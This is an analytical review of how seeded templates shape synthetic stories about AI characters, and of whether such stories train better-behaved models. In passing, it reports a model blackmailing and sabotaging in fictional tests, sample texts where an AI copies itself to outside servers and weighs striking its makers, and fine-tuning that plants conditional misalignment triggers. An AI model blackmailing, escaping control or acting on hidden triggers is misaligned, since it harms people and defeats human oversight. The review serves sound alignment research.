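Templates for stories about AI characters often vary the setting and the kind of text, as Hyperstition did with its long lists of eras and forms. These attributes readily change a story's scenery, but their effect on its plot is less certain. In a large test with 236 nationalities, the plot barely changed. Most of the evidence comes from fiction in general, and very little comes from stories about artificial beings.

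### Cosmopedia

Combining each subject with different formats and audiences is an established way to produce many prompts. A well-known early example is Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic training text that Hugging Face released in 2024. According to IndiaAI's *Cosmopedia redefining the synthetic data landscape with the largest open dataset*, it contains more than 30 million texts and 25 billion tokens. The texts include textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles.

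Hugging Face attributes the collection's variety to different seed data, formats and target audiences. The seed data included web text, which gave the model a subject to write about. Combining 1,000 web extracts with four formats and three audiences would give 12,000 prompts but only 1,000 subjects, because an extract about tides would lead to a textbook chapter, a blog post and a children's story all about tides. Tice and colleagues' documents have a similar structure, with scenarios instead of web extracts, so writing each scenario in more forms would not have given their AI character more kinds of decision to make.

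The audience can affect the plot. A story for six-year-olds can hardly be about falsified billing records, so it needs a temptation that a child would understand. Changing the audience from nurses to lawyers, though, might change only the vocabulary.

The Cosmopedia team stressed that prompts should cover many topics with few duplicates. Their code notes, copied by Ecosyste.ms, describe using separate prompts for each source of seed data and grouping the web samples by topic. The team also removed near-duplicates with MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two texts share, so it can miss a plot repeated in different words. A later Hugging Face page lists a second version of Cosmopedia and still emphasises varied prompts on a wide range of topics.

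Other developers moved towards having a model rephrase existing text, such as web documents. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, explains that writing everything from scratch is expensive and reproduces the generating model's quirks. Hyperstition takes a similar approach to fiction by retelling novels.

### One plot for 236 nationalities

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities, 11,800 in total. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with "Norwegian" replaced for each of the other nationalities. They included "potential" because without it the model had often summarised existing novels.

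The details changed with nationality. Norwegian stories had mountains, fjords and forest spirits, while Palestinian stories almost always had an olive tree. American stories took place in small towns rather than villages, contained nothing supernatural and featured a surprising number of trains.

The plot mostly stayed the same. The main character lives in a small community or returns to one, learns that it is losing its traditions or faces some threat, and brings people together to save it:

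- **United States:** A woman leaves a stressful job in the city, organises an event in her hometown and decides to stay.
- **Norway:** A girl meets spirits in the forest who warn her that the village or the natural world is in danger, and she rallies the villagers.
- **Ghana:** Young people have forgotten the old ways because of their smartphones, so the main character holds a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances.

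The stories had almost no romance and softened real conflicts. Some Indian stories broke the pattern because the main character left the village to get an education, although many of those characters later came back.

The Palestinian stories show that a setting can change the problem characters face. Their characters "stand firm" and "stand together" in an obvious conflict, while Norwegian characters mostly stand only in the literal sense. But the Palestinian characters, too, respond by relying on their community.

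The prompt may have encouraged the shared plot. Someone who asks for "a Norwegian story" seems to want a story about being Norwegian, and a story about reviving traditions fits that request. A prompt for a story merely set in Norway might have produced more varied plots. Rettberg and Wigers also used only one small model and closely read the stories for just four nationalities. They sampled many others and found that the content began to repeat after about ten stories per country.

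They suggest that the conflicts may be mild because developers train models to refuse requests involving harassment, extremism or self-harm, which are subjects that many novels and films deal with.

For stories about AI characters, the result suggests that a list of places will do little to vary the AI's decision. A setting seems more likely to change the decision if it removes the AI's usual solution. On a research ship that has lost radio contact, the AI can't report its mistake to head office and has to decide what to tell the crew. In an occupied city, an accurate patient record might put the patient in danger. A template could therefore vary the circumstances that make honesty difficult, with the place chosen to fit them.

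### Habits that persist across premises

A nationality gives the model very little to work with. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) used much fuller prompts in *StoryScope*. They took 10,272 published human-written short stories and had a model infer a writing prompt from each one, keeping its main characters, setting and general theme. Five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote stories from the same prompts. With the originals, this gave about 61,600 stories.

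The researchers used language models to compare 600 of the stories and propose questions about how they differed. This produced 304 questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether the main character's choice or an outside event resolves the story. Another model answered them for every story, and its answers agreed closely with those of people who checked a sample.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
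|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The main character's choice brings about the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| The resolution comes through understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Characters use dialogue for philosophical debate | 59% | 34% |
| Emotions appear mainly as bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| The story treats the main character's choices as morally mixed | 38% | 59% |

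These differences were consistent enough to identify AI stories without considering style. A classifier that used only the narrative features scored 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers also had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and overwrought prose. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9, so the rewritten stories kept most of their narrative features.

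Each model also had its own tendencies. GPT-5.4 used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources. Events escalated least in Claude's stories, and Gemini gave 88% of its stories a bleak setting. But all five shared the tendencies in the table.

Some of these tendencies suit stories about integrity. If the AI is the main character and its choice resolves the plot, the story has a decision point. But the model may make the choice too easy and then have the narrator explain the lesson. A project could instead ask for a subplot, a narrator who draws no moral, or a situation in which two good principles conflict. StoryScope can't show how well such instructions work, because its prompts described what each story was about and mostly left the technique to the model.

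The premise still influences the plot a good deal. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, compared 51,240 of the AI stories in pairs by different models. In some pairs, both models had the same prompt. In others, one model had a different prompt on a similar subject. The comparison uses this index:

index = (D_similar − D_same) / D_similar

where D_same is the average difference between stories from the same prompt, and D_similar is the average difference between stories from similar prompts. An index of 0 means that sharing the exact prompt makes no difference. At 0.4, stories from the same prompt are 40% closer.

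| Part of the story | Index |
|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.526 |
| Relationships between characters | 0.416 |
| Characters | 0.405 |
| Plot | 0.402 |
| Events | 0.401 |
| How information comes out | 0.389 |
| Order and pace of time | 0.326 |

The plots of two stories were 40% closer when the models had exactly the same premise, which suggests that a detailed premise can affect the plot in a way that "Norwegian" usually did not. When Sedaghat Payam kept only the 690 prompts that had a very close match, the average index fell from about 0.4 to 0.25, which makes sense because nearly identical premises should lead to similar stories.

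The low figure for time may mean that models arrange events in much the same way whatever the premise. Russell and colleagues found fewer flashbacks and jumps in time in the AI stories than in the human ones, which fits this explanation. But the index could also be low because different models handle time differently given the same prompt. The comparison did not change one attribute at a time, so the order of the table is only a rough guide to what a seed can change.

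### Genre

Genre appears to change the kind of main character a model writes. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected 4,400 stories in four genres from eight older, mostly small models. They had a model classify each main character, for example as lifelike or exaggerated, and as having clear or hidden thoughts.

| Genre | Typical main character |
|---|---|
| Domestic | Rarely exaggerated, but often stands for an abstract idea |
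| Romance | Almost always consistent, complete and easy to understand |
| Science fiction and fantasy | Most often exaggerated or symbolic; 59% have a fully resolved story |
| Suspense and thriller | Tends to be lifelike; almost always consistent and easy to understand |

A generator will probably treat most stories about AI as science fiction, the genre in which these models wrote the most exaggerated characters. Asking for a domestic story about an AI might therefore produce a more lifelike character. Asking for a thriller may add less variety, because the models almost always made the main character's thoughts and motives clear, even in a genre that depends on secrets. A thriller about an AI might still explain exactly why the AI acted as it did.

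Genre may not be the only cause of these differences. Brei and colleagues based each prompt on a human-written story from the relevant genre, so the premises changed along with the genre label. To isolate the label's effect, a project would have to give the model the same premise several times and change only the genre label.

*CroCoSyn* (Escouflaire, 2026) used two small models to write 25,920 film synopses, one for each combination of ten attributes. The attributes include genre (five options), setting (past or present), and the genders of the writer and main character. Every genre occurs equally often with each value of the other attributes, so an uneven mix of those attributes can't explain a difference between genres.

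In the first results, synopses used more words such as "deadly" and "underworld" when the prompt described the writer as a man, and more words such as "mother" and "secret" when it described the writer as a woman. An attribute can evidently change a story's subject matter by bringing in a stereotype. If a template always makes the AI's user a male detective or a female nurse, the generator may give each one a standard kind of problem.

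Genre also did little to hide the narrative habits that Russell and colleagues found. They sorted the stories into topics and compared the classifier's accuracy for literary fiction, science fiction, horror, adventure, fantasy and mysteries. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.46). This gives no reason to expect that switching to horror or mystery will remove the habits, though they may still be stronger in some genres than in others.

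Another option is to retrain the generator for diversity, as Solati Dehkordi and Lampos did. They rewarded variety in genre, tone, style and names, which raised measures of diversity by more than 9% on average compared with other methods. The rewards did not directly target the plot, so the events may not vary more even when the genres do.

The closest evidence on stories about artificial beings comes from a study by Nina Beguš, which Pohl describes in an article for the University of California. People wrote 250 stories and AI tools wrote 80 in response to a prompt based on the Pygmalion myth, in which a sculptor falls in love with his statue. The human stories were richer and more varied, while the AI tools repeated much the same story with slight changes. A familiar premise about a created being may lead models to a familiar plot, and the same risk probably applies to stories about a helpful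 AI.

### Point of view

The narrator may be a more useful attribute than the place or genre. Perspective had the highest value in Sedaghat Payam's comparison. It covers who tells the story, whose viewpoint it follows and how much the reader learns about the characters' thoughts. These features depended heavily on the exact prompt, which suggests that a generator would respond to an instruction about the narrator. This evidence is indirect because the study did not take one premise and change only the narrator.

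Suppose an AI tutor discovers that it marked a pupil's exam too generously. The grades are final, and nobody will check them. These invented passages show three ways to tell the story:

- **The AI as narrator:** "I could have left it. But her teacher plans his lessons around these marks, and he would have moved on too soon. I wrote to him before school."
- **A witness as narrator:** "The tutor's message was waiting when I got in. It had marked question nine wrong, it said. I hadn't asked."
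- **An unreliable narrator:** "I decided not to trouble anyone. She was so pleased with her grade, and I have always put her feelings first."

Two AIs can send the same message for different reasons. One might want the pupil to get the help she needs, while the other fears that somebody will find the mistake. First-person narration can make that difference explicit, but the narrator may also start to lecture. Narrators in StoryScope's AI stories often commented on the theme.

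The teacher's account would fit either motive, but it can show how the AI's honesty affects the people around it. The teacher may be grateful, irritated by the extra work or suspicious of a machine that admits mistakes without being asked. The prompt may have to forbid the teacher from explaining the AI's motives if they are to stay open, because a generator that tends to write clear characters could have him praise the AI's integrity in the last paragraph.

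An unreliable narrator is one whose account the reader has reason to doubt. The tutor in the third passage calls its silence kindness, so the story could show how an AI might talk itself into deceiving people. But the excuse is persuasive, and a reader might accept it unless the story also shows the harm the silence does. For example, the pupil could fail the next course because nobody knew she needed help.

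That story has a dishonest AI, which makes it unsuitable for many projects. The unreliable narrator could be a human instead. A teacher convinced that the AI tutor wants his job might describe each of its honest reports as part of a plot against him, leaving the reader to work out from the facts he mentions that the AI treated him fairly.

The form of a text often settles the point of view. An AI's diary gives its reasons, while a news article usually reports what the AI did and what other people said. Drawing the narrator first and then a form that suits it would avoid contradictions between the two. It would also keep the outside view from being overrepresented just because it is shared by many forms, such as news articles, police reports and witness statements.

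### Hidden stories about chatbots

Stories with completely different settings and characters can still put those characters in the same situation. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks this happened in Unslop, a 2026 contest for AI-written fiction run by Hyperstition AI. *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results* (networked, 2026), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, quotes the observation. Many of the stories seemed to have nothing to do with AI, but Gwern read them as allegories about a chatbot that has little power and must obey its rules. Some appeared to be arguments for giving AI systems more autonomy and fewer safety restrictions.

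Gwern named six of the contest stories as examples of "AI allegory steganography", a term taken from the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary text. The *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory* lists 18 files of entries by finalists and semifinalists, so the pattern would cover a substantial share of them, but most of the judges had not noticed it. One example is about an elf who has to produce endless text to do what other elves do naturally with their bodies. Another, "The Tallyman", is a horror story about a being that collects debts and can't take more or less than it is owed.

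A commenter who had just read "The Tallyman" found neither an allegory nor a moral. They suggested that the obsession was the reader's, and that Senator McCarthy would have found communism in half the same stories. Another commenter agreed that the Tallyman resembled an AI but found no message about giving AIs more freedom.

One commenter in the thread defends the allegory at length with details from the story. The Tallyman has the voice of a clerk who has offered help ten thousand times. A character traps it by showing it a text that turns its own rules against it, much as people use prompts to trick chatbots. The Tallyman also seems to feel something like regret when it can't show mercy, which the commenter considers unusual for this kind of horror.

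These details make the resemblance to a chatbot plausible. They are much weaker evidence that the story is an argument for fewer restrictions on AI, because human stories also often feature beings bound by strict rules, such as a genie who must grant wishes or a devil who must honour a contract. The readers also knew that AI had written the contest entries, which would make them more likely to look for an AI in the story. A fairer test would mix these stories with similar ones by people, hide who wrote them, and ask readers what each story is about. If readers found chatbots just as often in the human stories, the readers' expectations would explain the pattern better than anything about the models.

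If the pattern holds, it matters for collections such as Hyperstition's XXF stories, whose rules forbid any mention of AI. A loyal companion in Song Dynasty China could keep every promise while the story portrays those promises as confining. The story would pass a check for broken principles, so a project would also have to check whether the character seems to regret keeping the promises.

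## Do the seeds vary how the AI character shows integrity?

No published study appears to have measured how much the AI characters' decisions vary in a seeded collection, but the XXF template and its lists are public, so readers can work out what each slot can change. A seed varies how the character shows integrity, rather than just the setting, only if it changes at least one of four parts of the decision point: the temptation (what makes the alternative attractive), the downside of acting well, the character's reason, and the act itself.

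### One story, one change at a time

In a journal entry from Song Dynasty China, the being is a merchant's partner. A rival silk dealer offers it a large order if it reveals how much a customer owes. The being refuses because the customer told it in confidence, and the shop loses a season's income.

The table changes one slot at a time. No model wrote these stories, so this is an analysis of the template, not an experiment. The eras, forms, roles and principles come from the XXF lists, while the challenges and stakes are made-up examples.

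| Slot | New value | Resulting story | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era | Lagos in the 2040s | The dealer sells solar panels instead of silk. | Scenery |
| Form | Historical chronicle entry | The chronicle records the refusal and the lost order but not what the being thought. | How much the reader learns about the reason |
| Role | Child's tutor | A father asks what his son told the tutor. He has some right to know, so the being urges the boy to tell him. | Temptation, reason and act |
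| Principle | Not seeking power over others | The being could use the debt to make the customer obey it, and doesn't. | Temptation, reason and act |
| Challenge | A plea from the customer's daughter | She begs to know whether her father is ruined. The being pities her but still says nothing. | Temptation and cost |
| Stakes | The city's grain supply | The customer is secretly selling the grain reserve to pay his debts. Silence could let people starve. | Cost, and probably the act |

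The era has the least effect on the decision, yet the list of 304 eras is much longer than the lists of principles, roles and forms. A few eras can matter more. In 1930s Germany, for example, the rival dealer might become an official who wants to know where a family is hiding. Refusing to answer could get people killed, so the being may have to lie, and its duty to protect a confidence would then conflict with its duty not to deceive. But the era only makes such a story possible, since a generator could also set a story about a cake recipe there.

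The role matters when it gives the being a job, because a job determines who confides in it and who puts pressure on it. About half of the 41 roles, such as "central figure whose actions drive the plot", only describe how prominent the being is. These roles can determine whether the being has a choice to make, but they don't add a new kind of temptation.

To vary the character's decisions, a project could therefore use separate seed slots for the temptation, what the character stands to lose, and the reason for its choice, as Tice and colleagues partly do in their scenarios.

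### Seeds that contradict the character

Five of the 58 XXF principles, such as the ones about an AI presenting itself as artificial and not seeking personal relationships, conflict with other parts of the template. If the program draws the principles evenly, about 24% of the prompts (9,600 stories) contain at least one of the five.

The easiest way for a generator to handle such a prompt is probably to keep the relationship and ignore the principle. The generator could also follow the principle's exact wording. Most of the five restrict only what the beings claim, so a being could live with a family for forty years and never say that it loves them. That story would be unusual, but it would be more about reticence than honesty.

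A conflict of this kind can also produce a good decision. Suppose a mother in a fishing village believes the being is the spirit of her drowned son. The being could comfort her by playing along, but it gently tells her that it isn't her son. This preserves the point of the principle, that the beings don't pass for human, without mentioning computers. A project could make such stories more likely by rewriting each chatbot rule as something a character could do in any century.

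Under several other principles, the beings care little about their own benefit and prefer to obey, which makes them hard to tempt. A bribe would not work on such a character, so the pressure has to come from elsewhere, such as pity for someone the truth would hurt. An order could also supply the pressure, but if a master tells the being to falsify his accounts, the prompt may contain one principle in favour of doing it and another against.

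For the principles about racism and human extinction, the obvious villains also leave the being without a temptation, because the villain makes the wrong choice and the being only has to oppose him. A story without a villain could give the being a decision of its own. For the racism principle, a kindly innkeeper who is afraid of losing customers could ask the being to tell a foreign family that the rooms are full. For the extinction principle, a being that keeps a port's health records could notice the first cases of a plague, knowing that a report would close the port and ruin the people it works for.

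### Tropes and bad endings

A randomly drawn plot device can undo the conduct that the rest of the prompt is meant to produce. For example, TV Tropes lists the Face–Heel Turn, in which a good character joins the villains. In one of Hyperstition's novels, this trope would suit a treacherous friend of the hero, but a model could equally apply it to the AI. Aaron Silverbook says the AI companion in these novels doesn't turn evil in the third act, so the prompt has to rule out giving the AI this trope.

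One of the story features in TinyStories is a "bad ending", which is ambiguous in a story about an honest AI. It could mean that the AI gives in and lies, that the AI tells the truth and its owner replaces it, or that the AI tells the truth and a patient dies anyway. Only the first breaks the intended conduct. The other two may be worth including because they separate acting well from being rewarded for it. A prompt could allow them by stating that the ending may be bad for anyone, including the AI, as long as the AI acted honestly.

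Projects guard against this by fixing the AI's values or its action in the prompt, but a story can still fail to show the specified action clearly. Tice and colleagues print several aligned documents, including a randomly chosen passage from a science fiction thriller about an AI that has escaped human control. The AI considers striking first against its makers, then decides to reflect on its values before committing to a future. It doesn't contact anyone or give up any of its access. By comparison, the film summary about Lumen states the AI's choice plainly.

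An AI character can also do the right thing for a bad reason. In a lecture transcript from the same collection, an AI refuses a foreign government's offer of computing power, partly because it prefers to keep its autonomy. It has also already copied itself to outside servers, which the lecturer treats as background. These are two documents out of about 7.5 million, so they can't show how common such lapses are, but they do show that checking only the act would miss some of them.

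In Anthropic's rules, Kutasov and colleagues require any quote from a real AI model to be fully in line with the constitution, because a model could learn from bad examples that it behaves that way. They let the tone of the documents vary because they want a well-rounded collection that helps a model learn both what the constitution contains and how to act on it. For example, a columnist can mock Claude, as long as Claude's own words in the column are honest.

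### Why genre and conduct should be independent

If the AI is honest only in gentle fables, a model may learn honesty as a feature of fables. The remedy is to make the AI's conduct independent of the genre, so that for every genre

p(honest | genre) = p(honest)

This is always true in a collection where every AI is honest, because both sides equal 1. But the model is also trained on other text, including thrillers, where AI characters often betray people. Suppose it has been trained on 1,000 fables and 1,000 thrillers, each with an AI character, and the AI is honest in half of the fables and a tenth of the thrillers. A project then adds 1,000 stories about honest AIs.

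| Stories added | Honest AIs in fables | Honest AIs in thrillers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| 1,000 fables | 75% | 10% |
| 500 fables and 500 thrillers | 67% | 40% |
| 1,000 thrillers | 50% | 55% |

In this invented example, writing only fables widens the gap from 40 percentage points to 65. An even split narrows it to 27, and writing only thrillers nearly closes it. A project may therefore do better by favouring the genres in which AIs usually misbehave than by drawing all genres equally often.

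The gap matters because a real emergency, or a test that imitates one, can read like a thriller. Kutasov and colleagues think an earlier Claude model blackmailed people in a fictional test because it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test about sabotage, the model misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers concluded that Anthropic's safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats, had not prepared the model for situations in which it could use tools.

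Experiments on bad conduct show more directly that models can learn such ties. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

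The format of a text can have the same effect as its topic. In another of their experiments, 20% of the training examples were computer code with hidden security flaws and the rest were harmless chats. Under ordinary conditions, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. A story's form could presumably become a cue in the same way.

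*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that models learn to associate a subject with the grammatical patterns common in texts about it, and sometimes rely on those patterns over a sentence's meaning. It recommends varying the syntax within each subject. The equivalent for stories would be to vary the narrator and the temptation within each genre, so that the thrillers, for example, aren't all about bribes.

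*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* found something similar in models that had learned to misbehave under a special label. They often still misbehaved when the prompt negated the label, although the results varied widely between training runs.

None of these studies tested whether good conduct stays confined to a genre. There is also evidence that conduct learned in one context can spread to others where it is wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on advice that was right in its context, such as keeping and sharing research data so that others can check the results. The models then gave similar advice about mobile app users' private data. The share of misaligned answers to such questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, depending on the model.

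The two results may differ because of the examples the models had for comparison. Dubiński and colleagues included safe recipes that differed from the poisoned ones mainly in having no fish, so the model could learn that the bad conduct was limited to recipes with fish. Bakman and colleagues' training data had no examples about private data. Adding such examples substantially reduced the problem, while adding general safety examples did not. By this reasoning, the model is most likely to learn honesty as a feature of fables if it sees dishonest AIs in other genres, which it does.

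Bakman and colleagues' result also limits which attributes should be independent. The AI should value honesty in every genre, but what honesty requires depends on the situation. If the AI confesses, reports and discloses in every story, a model might learn to disclose even private information, such as a patient's records. The Song Dynasty story is useful because the right act in it is to say nothing.

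Varying the genre also doesn't separate traits that always occur together. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented three characters with two unrelated traits each. One, Ducky, explains science as a rubber duck would and discourages people from having friends. For each character, they trained models on 1,000 documents in six formats, from encyclopedia entries to novel excerpts. The documents alone did not make the models show the second trait. But after further training on only the first trait, the second appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to relevant questions.

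The same pair of traits appeared across varied formats, and the models learned the pair. The XXF beings are always honest, humble and inclined to obey, so later training for one of these traits might strengthen the others. Anthropic deliberately tried to use such links, with documents claiming that an AI that follows one part of the constitution also follows the rest. Kutasov and colleagues found imitations of ordinary web text and open-ended discussions of the constitution more effective.

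### Is a flawless AI monotonous?

If the AI does the right thing in every story, a reader knows the ending in advance. *Machining Friction*, an essay on such fiction, calls the texts formulaic and guesses that they are extremely dull. It argues that they should encode a pattern of acceptable action that a model can apply elsewhere, and that their literary quality isn't what matters. Silverbook finds the XXF stories too repetitive for readers but suspects that training needs even more repetition.

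A single decision repeated in every setting would leave the model with little to generalise from, though dullness itself may be harmless in training data. The XXF template partly solves this by allowing characters minor mistakes and real losses. The losses make temptation believable, and the mistakes create decisions that a flawless character would never face, such as whether to admit an error before anyone asks.

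The template's demand for a good outcome works against this, because honesty always turns out well. A model could learn from 40,000 such stories that honesty is a good strategy, which helps little when lying would work better. In some stories, the shop should never recover from the lost order, and the customer should never find out who kept his secret.

The AI's reasons can vary even when its conduct has to stay the same. Kutasov and colleagues use fiction partly because a narrator can describe how a character reaches a decision, and they want the model to learn that way of deciding along with the act. An AI in a pharmacy might report its own dosing error because the patient could be harmed, because the next shift relies on the log, or because it once promised the pharmacist to report everything. A list of reasons could serve as another seed, but the generator would need an instruction to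 build the scene around the reason instead of adding it in the last line.

Seeds can also vary the strength of the temptation. A commenter on *Special Persona Training* suggested interactive stories in which the AI at first picks between good options, and later has to choose well when a bad option is easy or somebody is pressing for it. Ordinary stories could vary this too if each seed had a slot for the amount of pressure. In a low-pressure story, the pharmacist asks the AI whether it made a mistake. In a high-pressure one, he has already blamed a colleague, the colleague has resigned, and he asks the AI to let the matter rest.

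## Does a more varied set of stories train a better-behaved model?

A more varied set of stories probably does train a better-behaved model, but nobody appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on two sets of stories that differ only in variety, then compare how the copies behave. The published experiments with stories about AI characters also changed the length, subject and number of the stories. Experiments that controlled variety better have been done, but they measured what a model believes or how well it answers general questions.

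### The results of Alignment Pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* reports the largest experiment with documents that show an AI making a decision. Tice and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a late stage called *midtraining*. In the main experiment, about 1% of the text in both stages was documents about well-behaved AIs.

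The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each asking for a choice between two actions in a scenario. Of these, 2,671 used the scenarios on which the documents were based. The other 1,503 used scenarios that were based on an AI safety textbook and had no documents written about them.

The added documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the covered questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions. The models had therefore learned more than the right answer to each covered question. The two sets of questions are still closely related, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both in the same format. Removing most text about AI from the training data, without adding anything about good AIs, lowered the rates less, to 31% and 22%.

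The researchers also tried adding fewer documents, later in training.

| Aligned documents | When the model read them | Documents per scenario | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| 5.5 billion tokens | Throughout | About 2,800 | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
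| 500 million tokens | During midtraining | About 250 | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| 500 million tokens | In a short extra stage at the end | About 250 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

The figures of about 250 are rough estimates based on the size of the whole collection. Before post-training, a small set of documents used late in training had more effect than the full set spread throughout training. After post-training, the full set did slightly better than the small set used at the very end. The amount and timing of the documents changed together, so the table can't isolate the effect of more documents per scenario, but it shows little sign of a large benefit.

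The study's first version suggests the same. It used about 559,000 documents, with roughly 123 aligned ones per scenario, while the later version used 14.9 million, with about 2,815 per scenario. In the first version, the researchers removed most other text about AI and added the aligned documents only during midtraining. On the covered questions, the resulting model chose the misaligned option 4% of the time, compared with 41% for a model trained on ordinary data. The most similar model in the later version did so 2.3% of the time.

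That is a small improvement, and the larger collection may not be the cause. The later model was trained on only 500 million tokens of it, so it got perhaps twice as many documents per scenario as the earlier model, rather than 23 times as many. The later documents also came from six generators instead of two and were shorter on average. Tice and colleagues note that misalignment usually reached its final level early in midtraining, which suggests far fewer documents might have been enough.

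### Long stories against dense documents

Tice and colleagues also tested two of Hyperstition's collections, adding either the novels or 28,872 of the XXF stories during midtraining. Models trained on either collection did much worse on the same questions than models trained on the scenario documents.

When the prompt told the model trained on XXF stories that it was one of the beings, it chose the misaligned action less often than a model trained on ordinary data. But the XXF model's training data also excluded most text about AI. In the main experiment, removing that text alone lowered the rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 31%, so the stories may have contributed little to the improvement.

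In *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook calls the results mildly positive but says he is now more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI a character. The stories seemed less effective than dense, repetitive text stating that certain beings are always good and that the model is one of them. He suggests next trying something like CocoMelon, a very simple and repetitive cartoon for small children.

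The published experiment doesn't really test this idea, because its dense documents described AI systems rather than the XXF beings. Tice and colleagues say a direct comparison would need XXF documents made from the same source as the dense ones. The dense documents also weren't simply repetitive. The table compares them with the story collections, including the later one by Kutasov and colleagues.

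| Collection | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document | Seeds that could vary the AI's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario documents, midtraining only | About 680,000 | 500 million | About 740 | 2,671 situations, each with two actions |
| XXF stories | 28,872 | 346 million | About 12,000 | 58 principles in sets of three; challenges; stakes; roles |
| Hyperstition's novels | 5,219 | 881 million | About 169,000 | Plot outlines and tropes |
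| Anthropic's later stories | About 12,000 | 30 million | About 2,500 | Psychological skills, such as setting boundaries |

The scenario documents repeat each decision about 250 times, but they cover 2,671 situations and specify a tempting alternative for each. The XXF stories have hundreds of eras but only 58 principles, many of which overlap. The result could therefore mean that varying the decisions helps more than varying the settings, rather than that repetition helps more than variety.

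Another likely explanation is density, the share of a text that describes how the character behaves. In an online discussion, one of the Geodesic researchers guessed that the XXF stories contain perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of the character's behavior as the scenario documents. Much of a long story is about the plot, the scenery and other people. If that ratio holds per token, all 346 million tokens of stories contain as much direct description as 17 million tokens of scenario documents. The model trained on scenario documents read about 29 times that amount.

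Tice and colleagues mention two more explanations. The scenario documents closely resemble the test, while the stories are mostly about everyday matters. A model with 6.9 billion parameters may also be too small to apply a lesson from a quiet folk tale to a question about deceiving its developers.

The scenario documents may themselves have a narrow effect, since they lowered some measures of manipulativeness and callousness but made little difference to five general personality traits. A test of ordinary dishonesty, such as hiding a small mistake from a customer, might have measured the stories' effect more fairly.

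### Anthropic's shorter stories

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, then on ordinary chats so that it could hold a conversation. They also trained a comparison model without the stories. They put both models in fictional situations where the AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often, although the stories did not target these situations.

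In a later experiment, adding the 12,000 stories about psychologically healthy AIs to a larger set of documents about the constitution reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone. The stories also added 30 million tokens of training text, which may account for part of the gain. A large mixture of documents and stories cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the stories.

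Any of several differences could explain why 30 million tokens of stories worked here when 346 million tokens of XXF stories did so little. Anthropic's stories are openly about AIs, explain the character's thinking, and are about a fifth as long. The researchers also used more capable models and a different test. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which property of the stories matters, and they did not compare more and less varied sets.

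Their experiments with chats suggest that varied situations are not enough. They generated tens of thousands of situations similar to the test and trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI's answers also reasoned about its ethics and values, misconduct fell to about 3%.

An even smaller set of 3 million tokens worked better. In its chats, users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the AI advises them. This set matched the result of 85 million tokens of situations similar to the test, with misconduct at about 1%. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step misconduct was 19%. A story project might therefore gain more from improving how its characters explain their choices than from adding more eras.

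Not every study finds that reasoning matters. The University of Oxford describes experiments in which researchers added text based on a constitution during midtraining. The models became less likely to blackmail people in test scenarios, but some other benefits faded when the models faced pressure or conflicting values. The presence of the text mattered more than its structure, and neither the order of the material nor the addition of explicit reasoning generally made a lasting difference.

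### Experiments that changed variety

Two sets of experiments come close to changing variety alone. Neither used stories about AI characters.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document fine-tuning to make a 70-billion-parameter model believe false facts, such as that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test the effect of variety, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only how many different prompts had produced them. The least varied set consisted of paraphrases of a single description of the fact.

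More variety made little difference when the researchers asked the model about the false fact directly, but it helped a great deal when the model had to use the fact without a reminder. These indirect tests included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The paraphrases differ from the other documents in kind as well as variety, so comparisons with them isolate the effect of variety less well.

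If conduct works the same way, a model trained on repetitive stories might say that an AI should admit its mistakes, yet fail to admit one while doing somebody's accounts. A test in which the model chooses between two described actions, like the one by Tice and colleagues, might miss this difference. Researchers who want to know whether variety helps would need to observe the model during a task.

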